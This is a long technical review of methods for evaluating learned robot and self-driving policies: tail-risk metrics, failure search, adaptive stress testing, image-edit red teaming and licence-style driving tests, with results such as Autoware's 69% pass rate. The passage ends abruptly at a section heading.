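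The researchers tested a policy on a real robot that poured ice from a red cup, and recorded only success or failure. The policy succeeded in 4 of 50 rollouts with a second red object on the table, and in 38 of 50 with objects of other colours. The lower bounds on the true success rates were 3.5% and 64.1%, so a user who needed 60% could accept the policy only in the second setting. This result is useful, but it covers only the success rate. The paper supports its bound on the full distribution with simulation and mathematical proof, not a hardware experiment.

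Most successors have gone back to the mean. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), which two of Vincent's co-authors helped write, compares two policies by running them in pairs and updating an evidence score after each pair. The evidence score starts at 1, and each pair of rollouts multiplies it by a factor above 1 if the new policy did better and below 1 if it did worse. The test stops when the evidence score reaches 20, which would happen at most 5% of the time if the new policy were no better. The test needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of rollouts, and graded scores often separated the policies faster than pass/fail results. But it compares the policies' average scores, so it would tend to favour B over A.

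*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators (2025)* and *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates (2026)* address the cost of real-world tests, and both focus on mean performance. *CORE-RL (2026)* also focuses on the mean, giving a lower bound on it for each of several performance measures within an operational design domain.

### Two or three rollouts in the tail

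One reason for this preference is that a tail estimate requires many rollouts. The worst 5% of 50 rollouts is only two and a half rollouts. If B's true chance of losing 40 is 2%, 36% of 50-rollout tests would contain no bad rollouts, and B would appear perfect. Another 37% would contain exactly one and give the correct CVaR of 16. The remaining tests, about 26%, would give 32 or 40.

*Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions (2025)* gives minimum sample sizes for confidence bounds that assume nothing about the shape of the distribution. At 95% confidence, its formulas require only 2 rollouts for the mean, but 59 for value at risk and 600 for CVaR, both at the worst 5%. The CVaR bound only starts to be informative at 600 rollouts. With fewer, the margin for sampling error, ε, exceeds 5%, so the evaluator has to allow for the possibility that the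 whole tail consists of the worst possible outcome. With 2,400 rollouts, ε is 2.5%, and half of the tail could still consist of that outcome.

These figures make tail metrics look somewhat worse than they are, because a bound that holds at every score at once is loose at the extremes. A tester who names one limit in advance and counts how often the robot exceeds it can bound that frequency with far fewer rollouts.

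Simulation can also make the measurement more efficient, because a simulator can often restart from any chosen state. Bourigault and colleagues use a small pilot sample to estimate which states contribute most to the uncertainty about CVaR, then run most of the remaining simulations from those states. In a small grid-world, this cut the mean squared error by 76% compared with complete rollouts that used the same number of simulated steps. They tested the method on toy environments, stock-control models and language-model workflows, so its value for robot arms is unproven. The pilot sample can also miss a rare disaster, and the method then runs too few simulations from the state that causes it.

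Evaluators can at least disclose how little data they have. *READY or Not (2026)*, written for software agents, requires them to report the effective number of observations behind the tail estimate. It also compares the upper confidence bound, rather than the estimate itself, with the permitted risk. Both rules would work equally well for robots.

### Who chooses the share?

There is no mathematical reason to prefer 5% to 1% or 10%. The choice hardly matters when comparing A and B, since A has the lower CVaR at every share below 80%. But suppose a third policy, C, loses 10 in each of 10 rollouts and nothing in the other 90. C's CVaR is 10 over both the worst 5% and the worst 10%, while B's drops from 16 to 8. A supplier who chose the share after seeing the results could therefore make either B or C look safer.

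*READY or Not* therefore requires the evaluator to fix the loss, the share and the permitted risk before looking at the results. The evaluator could instead publish CVaR for every share. Vincent and colleagues call one policy preferable to another only if its distribution is at least as good at every score. In that case its CVaR is no worse at any share, so the choice of share cannot reverse the ranking. When the distributions cross, somebody has to decide how much weight to give the extreme tail. Majumdar and Pavone show that any measure satisfying their six axioms is a weighted average of CVaRs at different shares, but they leave the choice of weights open. They suggest learning the weights from how people judge risks in the same setting, which would make robots as cautious as those people, though that may not be cautious enough.

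### The tested mix still matters

Like an average, CVaR depends on the mix of situations. For example, a robot might incur a loss of 1 in ordinary work and 100 when it strikes a hand, which it does in a quarter of the rollouts where a hand appears. The invented results below differ only in how often a hand appears.

| Share of rollouts with a hand | Mean loss | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.02 | 1.5 |
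| 5% | 2.24 | 25.8 |

The robot is the same in both rows, but its CVaR rises about 17-fold while its mean roughly doubles. At the lower frequency, strikes make up only half a per cent of the tail, and the rest is ordinary work. CVaR protects against a mix in which bad outcomes are up to 20 times as common as in the tests, but hands are 50 times as common in the second row as in the first. Reweighting the test results cannot account for hands if none appeared in the tests. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning (2026)* extends guarantees to the next unseen task, but assumes that it comes from the same distribution as the tested ones.

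A tester can calculate the tail separately for each scenario, though this may change the verdict. Suppose a robot loses 3 every time on dry days, while on wet days it loses 6 in 2.5% of rollouts and nothing otherwise. The CVaR over the worst 5% is 3 in each kind of weather, but 3.75 when the tester pools equal numbers of dry and wet rollouts. With a limit of 3, the robot would pass in each kind of weather but fail on the pooled data. Calculating separate tails also takes many rollouts, since 600 in each of 20 scenarios makes 12,000, and someone must first work out which 20 scenarios to test.

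## The case for searching for failures

Random rollouts are a poor way to discover which scenarios need testing, because a good policy will succeed in nearly every rollout. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid, trained to stand, that fell about once in 110,000 rollouts. A tester who ran it 1,000 times would have had a 99% chance of seeing no falls. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester would have needed about 330,000 rollouts, more than the humanoid's entire training used. Advocates of failure search would instead have the tester look for starting poses that make the humanoid fall.

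### Looking for the lowest score

Let *x* be the numbers that fix a test case, such as the gap and relative speed of a car cutting in, and let *X* be the set of values the tester allows. Let *Z* stand for everything the tester cannot control, including the policy's own random choices. If *R*(*x*, *Z*) is the score of one rollout, the search is for the test case with the lowest average score:

*x*\* = the *x* in *X* that minimises E[*R*(*x*, *Z*)]

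The answer depends on *X*. If *X* lets a car cut in one metre ahead at any speed, the search will return a crash that no driver could avoid.

When rollouts only pass or fail, the tester wants to find the case *x* with the highest probability of failure. Uesato and colleagues point out that testing that case repeatedly would be the quickest way to see a failure. Nobody knows in advance which case it is, and search methods differ in how they estimate it.

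Random search draws test cases from *X*, runs them and keeps the worst. It needs only a simulator and enough time to run the tests. But eight parameters with ten settings each give 100 million test cases, so a random search can easily miss a small region of failures.

Optimisation uses earlier results to choose the next test case. Suppose a robot arm passes 30 cm from a hand, then 24 cm from it after the tester moves the hand to the left. The obvious next test is to move the hand further left. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes tools that automate this kind of guess by minimising a measure much like the margins in signal temporal logic. Pass/fail results give an optimiser far less information than a graded score, but a graded score can also mislead it. The search may settle on a near miss that every small change makes safer, and never find a crash elsewhere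 in *X*.

### The likeliest route to a crash

Another driver can almost always swerve into a robotaxi at the last moment, so a search over other drivers' behaviour will find crashes for any policy. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the likeliest crash. Their method, adaptive stress testing, requires a model of how probable each disturbance is. A disturbance is anything outside the policy's control that can vary, such as the wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next step. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) defines the goal as the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. If the disturbances at successive moments are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and *p* is the probability of each in the situation where it arises, the search should:

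maximise *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ), provided that the run ends in a failure

Suppose a simulated robotaxi hits a pedestrian in two runs. In one, the pedestrian makes a single wild leap with a probability of 1 in 100,000. In the other, four mildly unusual things happen in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10, for a combined probability of 1 in 10,000. If everything else is equally probable, the second run is ten times more likely, so the search should return it. Engineers can probably also learn more from it.

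*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the procedure as a loop:

1. The search algorithm chooses the disturbances for the next moment, such as a pedestrian slowing down while a sensor places them 30 cm too far left.
2. The simulator applies the disturbances and lets the policy respond.
3. The simulator returns the probability of those disturbances and whether a failure has occurred. The algorithm doesn't need to know anything about the inner workings of the policy or the simulator.
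4. The algorithm receives a reward, which is higher for likelier disturbances. In the standard version that *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes, a run that ends without a failure also brings a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed one.
5. Over many runs, the algorithm learns by trial and error which disturbances earn the most reward.

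Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. They searched for near-collisions between two or three simulated aircraft and reported their findings to the developers. They also ran a differential search, which looks for situations where a new system fails and an older one does not. The work is a good precedent for failure search in a serious safety programme, although a collision avoidance system handles far fewer kinds of input than a robot looking at a kitchen through cameras.

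The search returns the most likely failure it has found, but a likelier one may exist. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars, where deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than the earlier tree search and did so more efficiently. The ranking of failures also depends on the disturbance model. If the model understates how often pedestrians stop halfway across a road, the search will rank the resulting crashes too low.

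### Good on average, lost in simple mazes

Two DeepMind studies from 2018 showed that a learned agent's average score can hide failures. In one, *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues tested agents that navigated 3D mazes from a first-person view. Such agents had recently matched people's average performance on randomly generated mazes. The researchers used an optimiser to change the maze layouts to lower the agents' scores, and found mazes in which the agents failed to reach the goal.

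These mazes were surprisingly simple. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) reports that random sampling almost never produced mazes with such high failure rates. It also reports that the rates stayed high even after many walls were removed, so the mazes' complexity does not fully explain the failures. Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures carried over to other agents, including some with very different architectures, which suggests that the agents failed partly because of something they shared, such as the kind of mazes they had trained on.

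Such rare mazes hardly affect an agent's average, unless the mazes it meets in use differ from the random ones.

Uesato and colleagues took on a harder search problem, in which a rollout returns only "failed" or "didn't fail" and failures are very rare. An optimiser would get the same answer thousands of times in a row. Their solution was to learn from worse versions of the same agent:

1. During training, they recorded each starting condition, how far training had progressed and whether the agent failed. Early versions failed often, so these records contained many failures.
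2. They trained a neural network on the records to predict the probability of failure from a given starting condition.
3. To test the final agent, they drew a batch of random starting conditions and ran only the one with the highest predicted probability of failure. They repeated this with new batches until the agent failed.

They tried the method on a car in a racing simulator and on the humanoid. The car failed if it hit a wall, and its starting condition was the shape of the track. The humanoid's starting condition was its pose. The table gives the results for the median of five agents in each setting.

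| | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Car: expected rollouts to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Car: expected time | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid: expected rollouts to find a failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: expected time | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for the car and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including that time, the search was still 27 times faster than random testing for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

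The same predictor helped to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 never failed, so a tester could only have chosen among those 36 by chance. By using the predictor to focus on hard starting poses, the researchers selected a version more than three times as reliable as one chosen by chance.

These large gains came from complete agents, not toy functions. The researchers acknowledge that the gains depend on the final agent failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. The method also suits reinforcement learning better than behaviour cloning, because an agent that learns by trial and error produces failures as it trains, while the demonstrations used to train a cloned policy are mostly successes. To collect similar failure data for a cloned robot arm policy, somebody would have to run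 weaker versions of the policy and let them fail.

### Where success turns into failure

Another way to search is to look for the boundary between the conditions a robot can handle and those it can't. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) does this for robot arms that pick up and place objects in a simulator. Each test case for the main robot, a Franka Panda arm, has eight parameters, including the object's mass, size, shape and friction, the number of obstacles and the error in the arm's joints.

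In the first stage, Kim spread 20,000 runs evenly over the possible conditions, 10,000 for the Franka and 10,000 for a second arm with a suction gripper. Kim then divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and kept the part where the Franka succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. In the second stage, Kim ran the Franka another 10,000 times within those narrower ranges. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

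Boundary search can produce an operating limit that an engineer can use. Kim's formula for the friction *μ* at which the Franka succeeds half the time with an object of mass *m* kilograms is:

*μ* = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*)

A 0.1 kg object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43. For 1 kg, the formula gives 0.82 but Kim's text gives 0.62, so anyone who wants to use the limit should recalculate it from the data. A factory would also need a much stricter boundary, because a robot at this one fails half the time.

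The kind of failure also changed with the conditions. When friction was above 0.8, the arm succeeded more than 70% of the time, but its most common failure was a collision. With less friction, it more often ran out of time or lost its grip. A search that only counted failures would have missed this difference in severity.

The evidence that the second stage helped is thin. In Kim's test, a statistical model compared a random failed run with a random successful one. It gave the failed run the higher risk 75.4% of the time with first-stage data and 78.0% with data from both stages. The paper reports the same 75.4% for evenly spread runs with the full budget, but doesn't explain why doubling the data made no difference. Looking at one parameter at a time can also miss failures that occur only under an unusual combination of several parameters.

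More importantly for learned policies, the controller in all these runs was a hand-written script. Kim tested seven learned models on a separate, fixed list of 68 scenarios, and all seven failed every scenario. When a policy fails even with ordinary objects in ordinary light, no search is needed to find its weaknesses. A likely reason for the failures is that the simulator didn't match the models' training, since one of them had scored 97.65% in a different simulator.

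### Editing the robot's view

Learned policies depend heavily on camera images, so testers can look for weaknesses by changing the images. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term red teaming from military planning, where one team plays the enemy to find flaws in a plan. The researchers wanted to predict how badly a change in the surroundings would affect a real robot arm, without having to test the arm under that change.

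The tester starts with photographs from the robot's usual workspace and uses an image-editing model to make changes such as adding a person or turning the table blue. The policy's neural network converts each photograph into a long list of numbers. If the numbers for an edited photograph are far from those for the training photographs, the tester flags it as an anomaly. The tester sets the distance threshold so that the share of ordinary photographs flagged equals the policy's usual failure rate. If 70% of the edited photographs are flagged, the predicted success rate is 30%.

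Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 rollouts on a real robot arm, covering 12 changes and two policies that each succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions. Changing the table's height cut one policy's success rate to about 10%, while a person standing near the table made little difference. The method correctly predicted that table height would matter more. Even an expert might not have guessed this, because the policy had trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in varied places.

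Across the 12 changes, the predicted success rates differed from the measured ones by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 real rollouts per change, chance alone could produce an average error of up to about 9 points. The predictions for the first policy are therefore about as accurate as this test could show, while those for the second are clearly worse. The method uses only the first images of a rollout, so it can't detect a change that doesn't alter them, such as a heavier object. People also chose the 12 changes, so the method only ranked them and did not search for new ones.

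Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, go further by simulating the whole rollout as video. They fine-tuned Veo, Google DeepMind's video generator, on robot data. Given the opening camera images and a policy's planned movements, the model generates what the cameras would see next. The policy then plans new movements from those images, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds.

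For the safety tests, the team generated pairs of scenes and instructions, then had a language model keep only those that contained a hazard, were ambiguous, and could be understood only by using both the image and the instruction. The team left out obviously dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter could reject those before the robot moved.

The paper reports two unsafe behaviours. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. Both behaviours came from the policy that had performed best in ordinary scenes, so a buyer who ranked the policies by average success would have chosen it.

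### How many failures did real robots confirm?

A failure in simulation may come from an error in the simulator rather than in the policy. Choromanski and colleagues show a generated video in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else, and they say that contact with small objects is still hard to simulate. The number of predicted failures that also happen on a real robot is therefore a basic measure of how useful a search is, but none of the three papers gives a full count.

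| Work | Prediction | Check on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | 12,851 failures in 30,000 simulated runs of a scripted controller | None, though Kim plans 500 real runs |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Success rates of two policies under 12 changes | More than 500 rollouts covering every change, with average errors of 10 and 19 points |
| Choromanski and colleagues | Unsafe behaviour in edited scenes, with no total given | Both behaviours shown in the paper recurred with real props |

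Choromanski and colleagues also ran more than 1,600 real trials, but these compared success rates on ordinary tasks and didn't test the safety scenes. On those tasks, the video model ranked the policies well but underestimated their success rates. For safety, two confirmed behaviours show that the method can find real problems, but we can't estimate how often it raises a false alarm because the paper doesn't say how many scenes the team tried or how many predicted failures it tested on the real robot. The paper also doesn't report whether the robot behaved safely in scenes where the simulator predicted no failure.

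A missed failure may injure somebody, which is worse than a false alarm that wastes an afternoon in the laboratory. A developer who uses such a simulator to approve a robot should therefore also test the real robot on a random sample of the scenes it passed in simulation, using dummies and props where people could be hurt.

### A failure without a probability

Critics of failure search can fairly ask what to do with a failure whose frequency is unknown. The search finds a scenario with a high *p* in the formula for expected harm, but it doesn't measure *f*. The number of failures found can't stand in for *f* because it depends on how hard the tester looked, so a careful developer may publish a hundred failures after searching for a month while a careless one may publish none after searching for a day.

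Adaptive stress testing gives the probability of only a single sequence of events. If the most likely crash sequence has a probability of one in a million per trip, and 10,000 other crash sequences each have a probability of one in ten million, the others together are 1,000 times as likely as the first. Uesato and colleagues estimate the overall failure rate by testing hard cases more often and then reweighting the results, but this requires knowing how often each starting condition occurs in use.

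An engineer often doesn't need to know how probable a failure is. A robot that touches a hand when someone tells it to hurry has a defect, and if more training data would fix it, there is little reason to measure its frequency first. Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions they predicted to be worst for one policy. After retraining, its success rates in those conditions rose twofold to sevenfold, and it also improved in normal conditions. Frequency matters more when a fix has a drawback, such as making the robot slow down near anything that looks like a hand. The objection is therefore much stronger against using a search to score or rank robots than against using it to find defects to fix.

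### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret than a random test that finds none. If a policy completes 300,000 random rollouts without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 100,000 rollouts, as long as conditions stay the same. The tester can't calculate such a bound from 300,000 test cases chosen by a search, because the search may have missed the parts of *X* where the policy fails.

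Weak searches have repeatedly missed failures that stronger ones found. Kohli and colleagues report that many image classifiers that seemed robust under weak attacks got almost every image wrong under stronger ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who was crossing the road. When they withheld hints such as the distance between the two, older reinforcement learning methods failed to find a crash in some versions of the scenario, but a newer algorithm found crashes in those versions. An engineer with only the older methods might have concluded that the car was safe there.

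A search that finds no failures can still be useful evidence if the tester knows how good the search is. The tester can measure this by running it on policies with known faults, such as weaker versions from earlier in training or copies that an independent team has deliberately damaged. Finding nothing in the real policy means little if the search catches only three of 20 known faults, but it is reassuring if the search catches 19, at least about faults of a similar kind. Using several unrelated search methods also helps, since they are less likely to miss the same faults.

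Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and relying on the random results if they turn up several failures. At worst this doubles the amount of testing. It also protects against a predictor that directs tests to the wrong places, though only for failures common enough to appear in a random sample.

### Turning failures into permanent tests

Programmers write small checks, called unit tests, and rerun them whenever they change a program. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) recommends a similar practice for learned agents that work with people, on the grounds that average reward isn't a reliable measure of robustness.

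To turn a failure into a permanent test, the tester first saves everything needed to reproduce it. Kim's records for the Franka, for example, have 26 fields per run, including the object's friction, mass and placement and the type of failure. The tester then removes whatever isn't needed to cause the failure, such as extra walls in the mazes, so that it's easier to see what went wrong. Next, somebody writes down what the robot should have done, such as waiting until the hand has moved away. Finally, the developer runs the test on every new version, several times if the outcome varies by chance. Because Ruderman and colleagues found that failures transfer between agents, one company's tests may also be worth running on another company's robot.

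Old failures lose their value as tests once a developer has trained on them. Uesato and colleagues tried searching for failures by replaying the starting conditions in which the agent had failed during training. For the median humanoid, this took about 10,000 rollouts to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. But one of the five humanoids passed every replayed case and still fell from other starting poses, because it had learned to handle the replayed poses without losing the underlying weakness.

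A developer can reduce this problem by keeping some of the failures out of training and by varying the test parameters each time, so that the hand enters from a different side or at a different speed. Lee and colleagues' differential search also checks for new weaknesses by looking for cases that the old version handled and the new one doesn't. Even so, a collection of past failures covers only what earlier searches found. If no search put a hand in the robot's path, the collection contains no test for one, even though the robot should obviously stop.

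## The case for a licence test of required manoeuvres

Driving examiners start from a list of things every driver must be able to do, such as stopping at a red light. They don't need crash records or a search algorithm to know that a learner should do this. Advocates of a licence test want regulators to start from a similar list for learned robot policies.

### How examiners mark people

British driving examiners sort mistakes into three grades. Their *Guide to assessment and marking*, from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), illustrates all three with a candidate pulling out of a junction.

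| Grade | What the candidate does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving fault | Looks, but misjudges the distance of an approaching car, which slows down safely | Counts towards a limit |
| Serious fault | Doesn't look properly and doesn't know whether anyone is coming | Fail |
| Dangerous fault | Doesn't look properly, misjudges an approaching car and forces the examiner to step in to avoid a collision | Fail |

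Candidates pass the British driving test if they make no more than 15 driving faults and no serious or dangerous ones, according to the government's page *Driving test faults and your result*. Breaking a traffic law, such as by driving through a red light, is a serious fault. A small fault, such as failing to check the mirrors, can also become serious if the candidate keeps repeating it. To grade a fault, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency tells examiners to imagine that the rest of the drive was perfect and ask whether that one fault would still fail the candidate.

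New Zealand's full licence test has a similar structure. The NZ Transport Agency's *Full licence test guide (class 1)* (2012) describes a 20-minute drive with eight assessed tasks: five right turns at junctions (which cross traffic, since New Zealanders drive on the left), a left turn, a lane change and a right turn at a roundabout. During these tasks the examiner marks skills such as observation, signalling and choosing a gap in traffic. Throughout the drive, the examiner also records "critical errors", which weigh more heavily, and "immediate failure errors", which fail the candidate at once. Touching a rubbish bin is an immediate failure. Stopping on a pedestrian crossing is usually a critical error if it affects nobody, but an immediate failure if a pedestrian has to hurry or walk round the car.

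The agency leaves the permitted number of ordinary faults out of the guide because it wants learners to prepare for safe driving, not for a fault allowance. New Zealand will drop this test, which is for people who already hold a restricted licence, on 25 January 2027. The Ministry of Transport says the changes that include this one will make licences cheaper and easier to get and improve road safety. How such tests work doesn't show whether they predict who will crash.

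Both countries tolerate some small faults but let a single grave one decide the result. The second part is an all-must-pass rule. Suppose a test has *K* required manoeuvres, and let *g*ᵢ be 1 if the candidate performs manoeuvre *i* acceptably and 0 otherwise. The two ways of scoring are:

average = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₖ) / *K*

all-must-pass = *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₖ

If a policy passes 49 of 50 manoeuvres and fails one, its average score is 98% but the product of its scores is 0. Adding another 50 easy manoeuvres that it passes would raise the average to 99% and leave the product at 0.

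An examiner could reproduce the result of the British driving test by adding up penalty points, with 1 for a driving fault and 16 for a serious or dangerous one, and failing anyone with more than 15. This rule still differs from an average because good driving doesn't cancel out faults, and a longer drive doesn't make each fault count for less.

The allowance for small faults also matters, because if every slip meant failure, a driver who handled each of 50 manoeuvres flawlessly 98% of the time would pass only 36% of tests. Anyone who writes a licence test for a robot therefore has to decide which behaviours the robot must perform to pass, because a long list of trivial requirements would make the test useless.

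### The proposal for self-driving cars

People have to pass a driving test partly because they differ in how well they see and drive. In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Sivak and Schoettle (2015) of the University of Michigan argued that self-driving cars would differ too, since each manufacturer uses its own sensors, maps and software. They also pointed out that some prototypes had trouble in rain, had driven little in snow and occasionally crossed the centre line on bends in good weather.

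Sivak and Schoettle's most useful observation is that a human driving test leaves out whatever all humans can do. No US state tests whether learners can recognise a fallen power line or a flooded road, presumably because everyone can. A computer vision system may not recognise them, so a robot's test needs extra items for abilities that examiners take for granted in people. Sivak and Schoettle also cite ethical dilemmas, such as a choice between two unavoidable crashes, as a reason for a test. This is less convincing, because they call such dilemmas rare and don't explain how an examiner would mark one.

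They also considered graduated licensing, under which young drivers start with restrictions, such as no driving alone at night, and lose them as they gain experience. They concluded that this reasoning doesn't apply to machines, because a self-driving car either has the hardware and software for a situation or it doesn't, and a thousand hours of daylight driving won't give it night vision. That conclusion is too strong for learned policies, because experience in one setting can help in another. The robot arm that Majumdar and colleagues retrained for three difficult conditions also got better in normal ones. A regulator would still have to test the policy in the new setting to know whether the experience had helped.

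Sivak and Schoettle accepted one kind of restricted licence. If a manufacturer is confident in its car except in darkness and snow, the car could take a test without those conditions and receive a provisional licence that excludes them. After an upgrade, the car could take the full test. In robot-testing terms, the provisional licence would cover exactly the operational design domain that the examiners had tested.

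One open question is whether a self-driving car would pass a licence test by obeying the law or by breaking it. Human drivers routinely go a little over the speed limit and roll through stop signs, and a car that merges at the legal speed into much faster traffic may be in danger. Driving tests for people require them to obey the law. In New Zealand, a candidate fails for exceeding the limit by 5 km/h for five seconds, even though plenty of licensed drivers do it every day. A regulator could apply the same standard to robots, but a robot that learned to drive for the test would then keep obeying the law among drivers who don't.

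Nine years later, Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's Mcity test track, called for a national driving test that self-driving cars would have to pass before using public roads. Krisher (2024) reported the proposal for the Associated Press in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*. At the time, US companies certified their own vehicles, and NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, had issued only voluntary guidelines, which didn't include a driving test. Liu said a car should have to show, for example, that it can turn left at a junction without a green arrow, halt at a stop sign, and notice and yield to a small pedestrian.

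Liu argued that a basic test wouldn't hold back good developers, because a company ready for large-scale deployment would find it easy. A test that easy can keep an incompetent system off the road, but it can't show which of two good systems is safer or how often either will crash. Liu acknowledged that no test could prevent all crashes. He heads a test track, so he has a professional interest in more testing, although that doesn't affect the logic of the proposal.

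### Building a test from 11,701 cut-ins

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) have since written such a test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* describes a Driver Licensing Test for cars on US city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and in sunny or cloudy weather. Its 14 scenarios cover 71.5% of crash types in real city driving. The researchers say they chose 14 because of limited resources and that others can add more. They pair the test with a simulated drive through random traffic to estimate a crash rate.

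The testers need no access to the car's software. They create a situation around the car and watch what it does. To turn a scenario such as a cut-in into a set of test cases, they proceed as follows:

1. They reduce the scenario to a few numbers. Since they can't control the speed of the car under test, they describe a cut-in by the gap between the two cars and the difference in their speeds when the manoeuvre starts. The other car then moves across at a constant speed along a smooth curve.
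2. They find out what happens on real roads. The team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a dataset of recorded traffic.
3. For each combination of gap and speed difference, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision.
4. They compare that figure with how hard human drivers braked in the recorded cut-ins, and assign the combination to one of five risk levels.
5. They divide the low, mid and high levels into cells, with more cells where the risk is high, and make each cell one test case. For cut-ins, this produced 46 test cases.

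A simplified calculation shows how the third step works. If the other car holds its speed and the tested car brakes immediately, the required deceleration is the square of the speed difference divided by twice the gap:

*a* = (Δ*v*)² / 2*d*

When a car cuts in 15 metres ahead and travels 10 km/h slower, the car behind can brake lightly, at 0.26 m/s², but it must brake hard, at 4.8 m/s², if the gap is 5 metres and the speed difference is 25 km/h.

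| Risk level | Required braking, compared with human drivers in the recorded cut-ins | In the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Among the gentlest 20% | No |
| Low | Harder than the gentlest 20%, but not among the hardest 10% | Yes |
| Mid | Among the hardest 10%, but not the hardest 1% | Yes |
| High | Among the hardest 1% | Yes |
| Infeasible | Harder than any human braking on record | No |

The test therefore leaves out the easy cut-ins that make up most of a random sample and those where a collision is unavoidable, which an unrestricted search can return. The human data give testers a reason to cap the difficulty at a particular level, but whether human braking is the right limit for a machine is a separate question.

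The testers run each case three times. A collision in any run fails the case, a failed case fails the scenario, and a failed scenario fails the whole test. A car that collides at random in one out of five runs of a case would still pass all three runs about half the time, so the rule detects consistent failures much more reliably than occasional ones.

### Autoware's 69%

The team ran the full test in simulation on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The 14 scenarios were made up of 723 test cases, which took 2,169 runs.

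| Scenario | Cases | Passed | Share passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 46 | 32 | 70% | Fail |
| Following a car | 40 | 40 | 100% | Pass |
| Car going the same way drifts out of its lane | 46 | 39 | 85% | Fail |
| Oncoming car drifts into Autoware's lane | 51 | 0 | 0% | Fail |
| Car turns left while Autoware goes straight | 57 | 36 | 63% | Fail |
| Autoware turns left | 53 | 53 | 100% | Pass |
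| Car turns right while Autoware goes straight | 72 | 33 | 46% | Fail |
| Autoware turns right | 37 | 26 | 70% | Fail |
| Pedestrian or similar road user crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 7 | 21% | Fail |
| Pedestrian or similar road user crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 50 | 100% | Pass |
| Autoware merges into a roundabout | 40 | 40 | 100% | Pass |
| Another car merges into a roundabout | 74 | 19 | 26% | Fail |
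| Stopped vehicle sticks out into the road | 84 | 84 | 100% | Pass |
| Traffic lights | 40 | 40 | 100% | Pass |
| Total | 723 | 499 | 69% | Fail |

Autoware passed 499 of the 723 cases, or 69%, but only 6 of the 14 scenarios, so it failed the test. The 69% depends on how many cases the testers wrote for each scenario. If they had added another 500 traffic-light cases and the car had passed them all, the average would rise to 82%, although the car and its licence result would be the same.

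An engineer can also learn more from the list of failed scenarios than from the average, because the list reveals faults that a developer can work on, such as late or weak braking. In seven of the eight, another road user enters Autoware's path by cutting in, drifting, turning across it, merging or walking into the road. Autoware copes with pedestrians on a crosswalk every time but hits them in 26 of 33 cases when they cross elsewhere. In one of those cases, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, which made the case low-risk. Autoware braked only when it was very close, never harder than 2.5 m/s², and hit the pedestrian. In another case, a car turning left across its path required braking of more than 4.3 m/s². Autoware reacted within a second but reached only 3 m/s².

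All 51 cases of an oncoming car drifting into the lane ended in failure, and chance can't explain this because the cases ranged from low to high risk. If such cars are rare on real roads, these failures would barely lower an average success rate, but they are enough to fail the test under the all-must-pass rule.

Liu and colleagues chose Autoware because it is available to researchers, and they note that it may perform worse than commercial systems such as Waymo's. The experiment therefore shows that the test can fail a weak system and locate its weaknesses. Nobody has yet published results for several commercial systems on all 14 scenarios, so it is not yet known whether the test can distinguish between them.

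The pass rule is also narrower than a human examiner's, because only collisions count. A British examiner can fail a learner for pulling out without looking, even if the road is empty. Under the collision rule, a car that misses a pedestrian by a few centimetres passes, and one that stops in the road whenever it detects another vehicle would also pass if nothing hit it. In the scenarios Autoware passed, its average reaction time was 1.02 seconds when merging into a roundabout and 1.31 seconds when responding to people on a crosswalk, slower than three quarters of human drivers.

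### Ten passes for a Tesla

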